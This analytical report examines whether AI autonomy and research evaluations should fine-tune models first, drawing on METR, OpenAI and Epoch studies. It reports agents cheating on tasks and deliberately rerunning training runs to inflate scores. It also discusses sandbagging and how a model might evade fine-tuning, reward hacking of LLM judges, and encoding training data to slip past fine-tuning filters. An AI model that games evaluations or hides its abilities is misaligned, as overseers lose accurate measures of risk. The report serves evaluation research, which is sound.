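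The usual obstacle to fine-tuning by outsiders is access to the model. Outsiders can train Kimi or Qwen models however they like, if they can pay for the computers and build the tasks. For a closed model, they depend on whatever fine-tuning service the developer offers, as METR did in 2024. Outsiders have not produced large gains on Claude or GPT models, but this is mostly because of limited access, so it is weak evidence about how much those models could still improve.

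To show convincingly that more fine-tuning can't improve a model, outsiders would need full access to the weights, tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and reliable tests. They would have to train on increasing amounts of data and find that scores on new tasks stayed flat. A single failed attempt isn't enough, because bad data can produce the same result, as the original SWE-Gym tasks did for Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Pro.

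## How do developers and evaluators elicit autonomy in practice?

In 2024, METR published guidelines under which evaluators fine-tune a model for agent work before measuring its autonomy. In its recent tests of commercial models, METR has relied mostly on good scaffolds and on fixing obvious faults. OpenAI has used RL to estimate how dangerous others could make one of its open models in biology and cybersecurity, but it did not test autonomy. Many of METR's older tasks have since become too easy for the strongest models, and METR now also studies how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies.

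### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to make all of those improvements first. It gives three reasons for not testing the model as it is. Someone who steals or downloads the model can fine-tune it. Users of a closed model will try many prompts and tools. A developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tests, which is harder to hide if the evaluator tries to raise the score.

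The first step is to give the model at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and general agency. The evaluator also supplies the best available scaffold, with a command line, room for reasoning and a way to handle tasks that exceed the context window. After this step, the model should reliably follow the tool format and make a reasonable attempt at the goal. If several fine-tuned versions exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

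Next, the evaluator runs the agent on a development set, which contains practice tasks separate from the test. They look for the most important causes of failure, try to remove them by training the model or improving the scaffold, and repeat. They can stop once they have fixed every failure that has a simple general fix, and either all the other major types of failure or the five biggest causes.

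During the final test, the evaluator repairs only some of the failures, and sorts them into three types to decide which. A "spurious" failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A small amount of training, a better scaffold or a bug fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on nearly every other task. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn what it lacks. A "tradeoff" has an easy fix for the current task, but it could make the agent worse at other tasks.

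Evaluators repair all spurious failures, even at test time. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures in the score. For failures classed as tradeoffs, evaluators decide in advance whether to repair them during the test or work on them only with the development set.

### Sorting three failures

MiniMax-M2 scored 0% under OpenHands because it kept looking for the code in the wrong directory. The model made the same mistake every time, anyone reading the trajectories could see it without knowing how to program, and one correction would help on every task. METR uses signs like these to identify spurious failures, so this case is easy to classify, and the evaluator should fix the fault and rerun the tasks.

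Kimi K2.7 Code treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, a failure that is harder to classify. METR lists wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept as an example of a real failure, so the run would count as failed. But Surge AI's RL later corrected this failure. A "real" failure may be hard to fix during an evaluation yet disappear with enough training.

Suppose an agent reruns a project's entire test suite after every small edit and runs out of tokens before finishing. Telling it to test less often would let it finish, but on another task the same instruction might make it submit a fix that breaks something else.

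These examples also show how far repairs can replace fine-tuning. Bad tool calls and premature submissions are usually spurious failures, so an evaluator can correct for them without training the model. Many scaffold conventions, such as when to stop reading and start editing, are closer to tradeoffs. Poor planning and poor judgment about code are mostly real failures, which test-time repairs do not address.

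The guidelines leave the evaluator a lot of discretion. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 test tasks, and 15 of its failures are spurious, 15 are tradeoffs and 30 are real. The guidelines allow the evaluator to rerun the spurious failures, which raises the score to about 47 if they succeed as often as the other 85 attempts did. They also allow the evaluator to count the spurious failures as successes, which gives 55, or to count the tradeoffs as successes too, which gives 70.

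METR adds several checks. If the agent scores much higher on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks, and a less specialized agent might do better. Success should fall as tasks get harder, and many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If excluding or rerunning attempts substantially lowers the score, someone may be gaming the evaluation. Evaluators should also try the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4, and they can try it on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure uncovers the hidden ability. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

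When METR published this procedure, it had not yet used it in a full evaluation or tested whether the three categories behave as expected. It called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only." METR's *Resources* estimates that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, and warns that misclassified failures can make the score too high or too low.

### How METR tests models now

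METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a shorter process. METR first tries the model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix any spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total, and checks for cheating and for attempts that ran out of tokens. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. The 2024 process also included the development set and these fixes, but this description does not include fine-tuning.

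The results suggest that training could still raise some scores. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In RL, an agent learns most from tasks with mixed results. If training made the agent reliable on all of those tasks, its success rate on tasks of this length would reach about two thirds, by this report's calculation, even if it still failed every task it had always failed before.

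In November 2025, METR, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's new closed model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to assess whether six more months of development could produce AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or that can acquire computing resources and keep itself running without human help. Using 170 tasks, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

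It then looked for reasons this estimate might be too low. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, although tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. It also tried other scaffolds and changed how it scored the runs.

| Change | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| none (main result) | 2 h 42 min |
| exclude seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| count cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
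| both of these | about 5 h 15 min |
| use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 h |

The scoring decisions alone could nearly double the horizon. Under the 2024 guidelines, failures caused by faulty tasks count as spurious, and an evaluator would repair them. METR kept the seven tasks in its main estimate and warned that excluding them would introduce bias, because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. The Codex result is rough because METR could not run that scaffold on exactly the same tasks.

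METR reports no fine-tuning of its own. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities. METR did not verify these statements. It also had little time. Eight days after first getting access, METR learned that a bug might have affected the final version of the model and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI had to approve the published report, although METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

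To allow for further improvement, METR extrapolated the growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models, assumed that OpenAI might have had a similar model 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered anything below 20 hours too low for either danger. This forecast covers some of what fine-tuning would reveal, because it includes the gains that OpenAI normally gets from better training.

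But the margin was smaller than it looked. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that an ordinary new model could come close to a supposed worst case two months early. The estimate doesn't refute the forecast, because the model came from another company and METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

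A developer can train its own models as much as it likes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights, to learn how capable the model would become if a skilled group deliberately trained it to do harm. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refuses harmful requests, which is of limited use because anyone can train the refusals away.

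Wallace and colleagues imagined attackers who had technical expertise and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own RL methods, with tools, to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the resulting model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse.

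Overall, the trained model remained less capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In biology, it roughly matched or slightly exceeded the best open models. OpenAI took these results as evidence that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and they contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison with other open models somewhat overstates the added risk, because those models did not get the same training.

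The study did not test autonomy. OpenAI's safety framework also tracked AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because the model was not close to the "High" threshold and further fine-tuning was unlikely to raise these abilities much. The first reason was strong for a model released in 2025, but the second was a prediction, and there is some evidence against it. In Golubev and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b solved far more SWE-bench Verified tasks with ten attempts than with one. RL can often narrow such a gap, so it might have made the model a much more reliable software agent, though still far from doing AI research by itself.

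The study's threat model covers people who obtain the weights and train the model further, which anyone can do with an open model. For a closed model, the same test would estimate what someone who stole the weights, or the developer's own staff, could achieve.

### Longer tasks and less certain scores

Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval was wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks were also uncertain, since METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

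If fine-tuning doubled a 12-hour horizon, the new estimate would still lie well inside that interval. Comparing the same model before and after training would be more precise, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both scores in the same way. But this only helps if the tasks are hard enough to leave room for improvement.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold gain in time horizon from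 fine-tuning a weak model may reflect a fairly small improvement in ability.

METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the skills that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. RL is also hardest to use for elicitation on these tasks, because a test suite can't check whether a research idea is good.

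Benchmarks may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because they compare internal data with extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones. METR had already cited the gap between benchmarks and real work in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report as a reason to worry less about underestimating a model.

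### Evidence from inside the companies

The alternative is to look at the work AI already does for its developers. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It notes that the report relied on internal AI research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey on internal use of Anthropic's models. Much of this evidence was not public, although METR had seen some of it through other work.

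Anthropic changed its threshold for the automation of AI research in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities could be stronger than the company believes.

Outside reviewers have had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities depends on the quality of the elicitation behind it, which reviewers can't improve by reading documents.

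METR had much more access in a separate study of how AI affects research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included data on pretraining and RL, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. An outsider could use records of RL runs to see how much a model's scores rise with further training, without having to train anything.

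In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Readers can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the redactions to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, generally hid nothing important to the conclusions.

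With the greater access, METR also partly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Evidence from a developer's daily use of its own models avoids some elicitation problems, because staff have strong reasons to get the most out of the models and can build scaffolds or train new versions when something fails. But it shows only how the model performs as the company uses it now, not what the same weights could do after training for a different purpose.

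METR is also testing a more controlled way to measure how much AI helps researchers. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. A person working with the model can correct a malformed command or a wrong directory immediately, so spurious failures affect the result less than they would in an autonomy test. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how far either model would have got alone.

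## Should autonomy and AI research assessments include agentic fine-tuning?

Assessments should include agentic fine-tuning when someone could realistically train the model and the gain could change the conclusion. This applies to any strong model with open weights, and to models near a danger threshold that are still inside the companies that build them. For other hosted models, good scaffolds and a safety margin are usually enough, provided evaluators have set the margin by training a comparable model. AI research ability is harder to assess this way, because published attempts to train agents for research have improved their execution more than their ideas.

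### The case for training the model first

A developer that wants to show its model can't run a research project by itself has to show this for plausibly modified versions as well as the model it sells. METR's 2024 guidelines start from this premise, which is hard to dispute. Deciding which modifications are plausible is difficult, because almost any model would become dangerous with enough training, and that much training effectively produces a new model.

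The argument also requires that someone have the access needed to modify the model. For some models, nobody outside the developer has it.

The case for including agentic fine-tuning depends on the training being cheap for what it achieves, and in software engineering and web use it often is. SWE-smith's tasks cost little more than $1,000 to make, and Fara-7B's web trajectories cost about $150,000 by this report's calculation. Training compute adds to these figures, but the total is still tiny compared with the cost of a leading model.

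If all this holds, a score measured without agentic fine-tuning may be too low, but not necessarily for a particular model or by enough to matter. By this report's calculation, fine-tuning would have had to multiply GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by 7.4 to raise it from METR's main estimate to METR's 20-hour threshold, or by 3.4 to raise it from the top of the confidence interval. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily as an agent, so a gain that large was unlikely and METR could reasonably leave fine-tuning out. If the horizon had been 12 hours, a factor of 1.7 would have been enough, and leaving fine-tuning out would have been much harder to defend.

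### Objections and replies

Models that developers have already trained as agents may gain little from more training. The best evidence is OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b, in which Wallace and colleagues trained the model with RL on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Other methods, including SFT on successful trajectories from a precursor of OpenAI's o3, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised, since the model had already had extensive agent training.

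But most of the failures they describe had little to do with hacking. The agent misjudged how long its tools could run, wasted time on slow commands, abandoned promising approaches and guessed. More hacking puzzles are an odd way to fix these habits, and a broader set of long tasks might have worked better. Kimi K2.7 Code, which Moonshot had built for coding, still gained a good deal from Surge AI's RL. Earlier agent training is a good reason to expect a smaller gain, but not to assume there will be none.

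Narrow training may also inflate a model's score without making it more capable in general. Gains often carry over poorly to other kinds of task, so if the training tasks resemble the test, a high score may mostly reflect practice. Evaluators can reduce this problem by training on tasks that differ from those in the test. In some cases, though, a narrow ability is dangerous by itself. Someone who wants a model to break into one kind of server doesn't need it to improve at anything else. A narrow gain matters much less for automating AI research, which involves many kinds of work.

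Training also takes time and access that outside evaluators rarely have. METR had ten days before its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which left no time to build a training set. This is mainly a reason to have the developer do the training, since it has the weights, software and staff. An outsider can choose the test tasks and check the results. But a developer has less reason to try hard when a high score would delay a release, so the outsider also needs to see how much effort went into the training.

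The alternative that takes the least work is to skip fine-tuning and require the model's score to stay well below the threshold. This can work, but evaluators have to decide how wide the margin should be. The same trajectories can help a general-purpose model far more than its coding-specialized version, so a margin based on one model could be several times too large or too small for another. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient and, ideally, to check it afterward, either by having a second team try to improve the model or by comparing the margin with the model's later performance. With checks like these, evaluators still have to train some models, but not all of them.

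A margin for fine-tuning is also only as reliable as the measurement it is added to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 71 hours after discarding attempts in which the model had cheated, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that range is almost 900 times the bottom, so even a generous allowance for fine-tuning would be small compared with this uncertainty. METR did not consider the estimate robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not fully automate AI research.

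### Who could train the model?

| Situation | Who could train it | With what resources | What to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| open or stolen weights | anyone who downloads the model, or the thieves | any method they can afford | full training by the developer, plus a margin |
| hosted, with a fine-tuning service | customers | the methods and data the service accepts | training through that service |
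| hosted, without one | only the developer | not applicable to outsiders | strong scaffolds and prompts, plus a margin |
| used inside the developer | staff, and agents working for them | the weights, RL software and company computers | the best internal version and its training records |

Wallace and colleagues imagine attackers who are skilled and well funded but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. For open weights, this is a sensible reading of "plausible", because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from downloading one. These attackers can also make repeated attempts at a task. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b would solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each. A well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws could afford that many attempts, but making them against a live system would be risky because its owners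 might notice.

OpenAI's staff are probably better at training models than most attackers. However, nobody can recall open weights, and people will keep working on them with methods that don't exist yet. No single team can try everything that all those people will, so the developer needs a safety margin even after thorough training. Attackers may also come to need less expertise. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly underspecified prompt, though it did so inside OpenAI.

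The same test works for stolen weights, but evaluators must also judge how likely a theft is and who might commit it. A government could spend far more than Wallace and colleagues assumed.

A fine-tuning service gives customers much less freedom, because the company can choose the training method, inspect the data and shut down an account. Evaluators should use the service as a customer would, with its filters switched on, and then try to get past them. For example, they could teach the model a code that makes each training example look harmless. A separate score, measured without these protections, would show what the model could do if its weights leaked. If the company later offers RL on customers' own tasks, the old result no longer covers what customers can do.

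If the company doesn't offer a fine-tuning service, users can only prompt the model and build scaffolds around it. The case for including fine-tuning in the assessment is then weakest, as long as the weights are secure. Users can still record the model's trajectories and train another model on them if the company doesn't stop them, but this improves the other model, which needs its own assessment.

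A developer's staff have every means of training the model, and they are also the people most likely to want it to do AI research. Ordinary product development already elicits much of what the company wants to sell, so a separate training exercise would add most for abilities the company hasn't been training deliberately. For AI research, the alternative is to measure how much AI speeds up the company's work, as METR did at Anthropic. But METR (2026) points out that acceleration in capabilities is a lagging measure, because it shows up only once a model with the new capabilities exists. A training test might give earlier warning.

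### Training agents for AI research

A test suite can often grade a bug fix in seconds, but checking machine-learning code may require training a whole model. On standard problems, this takes nearly 200 seconds per run, according to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. An attempt with 20 runs would take more than an hour, and RL needs a great many attempts. The Meta paper used agents to generate artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data points each, which cut a run to under 15 seconds. After RL on these tasks, the models' medal rate in real data-science competitions was 20% to 67% higher, in relative terms, than after SFT.

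These tasks come with a defined problem and a numerical score. *KLong* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce published machine learning papers without the original code, which is closer to research. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours. An agent wrote a marking scheme for each training paper, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet supplied thousands of trajectories. These were too long for the student model's context window, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces and began each piece with the part where the agent reads the paper. For RL, they stopped attempts after two hours at first, then four, then six.

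| Stage | Score on PaperBench (20 papers) |
|---|---|
| general SFT only | 38.6 |
| SFT on paper trajectories | 55.9 |
| RL, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| RL, four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| RL, six-hour limit | 62.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (the teacher) | 69.8 |

This is good evidence that a model's score on research tasks before fine-tuning can be much too low. By this report's calculation, SFT accounted for 72% of the gain. Much of the gain may come from persistence, since the average attempt grew from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours. If so, a scaffold that kept the original model working longer might have produced some of the same improvement.

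The later RL stages improved performance on other tasks only slightly. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.8% to 62.8%, and the number of hard command-line tasks it solved rose from 7 to 8 out of 48. The paper doesn't report the same comparison for the SFT on paper trajectories, which was the larger step, so its effect on other tasks is unknown.

Grading is another difficulty. During KLong's RL, a language model graded the attempts. Using automatically written marking schemes, it gave GPT-5 60.7, while the benchmark's official judge gave it 52.3 using human-written schemes. Both methods ranked the three models in the comparison in the same order. *Marathoner* (2026) describes relying even more heavily on a judge, which adds 0.5 to the reward when it decides that the agent did something highly valuable late in a long attempt. This gives the agent more guidance than a single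 final grade, but the agent can also learn to raise its reward from the judge without doing the task better.

Reproducing a paper is still much easier than inventing its method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

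Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and when Epoch adjusted for that and counted only the legitimate part, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate the results.

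The agents had trouble implementing a known method as well as inventing one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorized details of SDPO, got the highest score by reimplementing part of it, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper.

Epoch tested the models as their developers supplied them, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning would add. Execution looks trainable, because evaluators could make practice tasks from older papers and score them automatically. But a reward based on the final score would also encourage the reruns. Good trajectories are scarce, because a paper usually presents the method that worked and leaves out most of the failed runs that led to it. Each paper also stops being a fair test of invention once newer models have been trained on it.

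Training models directly to propose better research ideas has been disappointing so far. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed research ideas, an automated system turned them into code and ran them, and RL rewarded the ideas that worked. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, with the same approach, running one batch of ideas in parallel took 256 GPUs for ideas about RL and 1,024 for ideas about pretraining. The average reward rose during training, but the best ideas did not get better.

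*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) discusses a likely reason. More than 90% of the ideas ran successfully, but those with longer reasoning failed more often. Simple ideas were a safer way to earn reward, and the model converged on them. The researchers proposed building a better system for carrying out complex ideas. If they are right, the experiment partly measured the limits of the system used to run the ideas, and the model may be capable of better ideas than it produced.

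For now, evaluators can use fine-tuning for the parts of research that have a clear score, such as reproducing results and tuning models. For open-ended work, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls for measuring how quickly targeted training and better scaffolds overcome agents' lack of creativity and judgment. The researchers plan to repeat their shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of a strong unpublished paper. Running these evaluations before and after fine-tuning would directly test whether it improves open-ended research.

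### When fine-tuning doesn't reveal the limit

A score after fine-tuning shows that the model can do at least that well. Evaluators can treat the score as an upper limit only if they assume that whatever held the model back also appeared in the training tasks, and that training removed it.

Weak demonstrations can make the second assumption false. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. This probably suits an agent, which can try many small changes quickly. Fine-tuning it on records of people at work would teach it to check less often and might make it perform worse.

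Training can also be too inefficient to bring out a skill. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and an evaluator may have only a few dozen for a skill that takes thousands to learn. Other skills may be almost impossible to train directly. For example, a model might be able to learn from experience over a month-long project because it has generalized from shorter ones. An evaluator could hardly run enough month-long attempts to train that ability, so fine-tuning might never elicit it.

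The hardest case is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, for instance to appear less dangerous. If the model also sandbags on the training tasks, fine-tuning should fairly easily teach it to make a proper effort. For the password-locked models, a single demonstration was often enough. But the model might sandbag on only one of an evaluator's ten dangerous tasks, such as one that tests whether it can secretly coordinate with other models. If the evaluator picks five tasks at random for training, that task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test set, and training on the others may not stop the model from sandbagging on it.

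SFT can also fail to prevent sandbagging because the model's context contains an expert's text during training but its own text during the test. A model that can distinguish the two could imitate the expert faithfully and still sandbag when it works alone. Evaluators can make the distinction harder by training on the model's own attempts, with only occasional passages replaced by an expert's.

RL avoids that problem because the model learns from its own attempts. But RL can only reinforce what the model tries, so a model that avoids every promising strategy never gets rewarded for one. Evaluators can counter the crudest version of this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. This helps less when they don't know the best strategy.

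Success at uncovering the abilities of password-locked models is encouraging, but a model that learned to sandbag on its own might hide its abilities differently. Other evidence also helps. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI review the model's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review is useful only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

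These problems are reasons to treat the score after fine-tuning as a minimum. They don't make the score without fine-tuning more reliable, since it may also understate the model's abilities.

### Designing the test

The training and test tasks should come from different families of work. Bugs from two Python projects, for example, are too similar. An evaluator could train the model on bug fixing, data analysis and office work, then test it on reproducing papers. But this may understate what somebody could achieve by training for one job, so the evaluator can also train a second copy on the same kind of task as the test. If the untrained model scores 20%, the broadly trained copy 28% and the specialized copy 45%, then the 28% is the better guide to general autonomy and the 45% to what a determined group could get from the model on that job.

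Evaluators should report every version, including the starting model, under several scaffolds, at least one of them absent from the training data.

Evaluators should also publish the number of trajectories and RL attempts, the compute and staff time they used, and the methods that failed. OpenAI reports GPT-5.6's scores as curves by amount of reasoning instead of single figures. A similar curve for training would show whether the score was still rising when the evaluator ran out of data, though a flat curve could reflect sandbagging instead of a real limit.

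If the assessment includes agentic fine-tuning, the margin has to cover only what the training may have missed, so it can be narrower than for a model assessed without it. A model with open weights needs a wider margin, because training methods will improve while the weights are still in circulation. For a hosted model, the developer can repeat the assessment and restrict access if the result changes. If the margin is also meant to cover new models, it will shrink quickly. According to Newsroom America, METR originally found that the length of tasks leading models can complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, if a developer's trained model has a horizon of 5 hours, its new models would reach a 20-hour threshold in about eight months.
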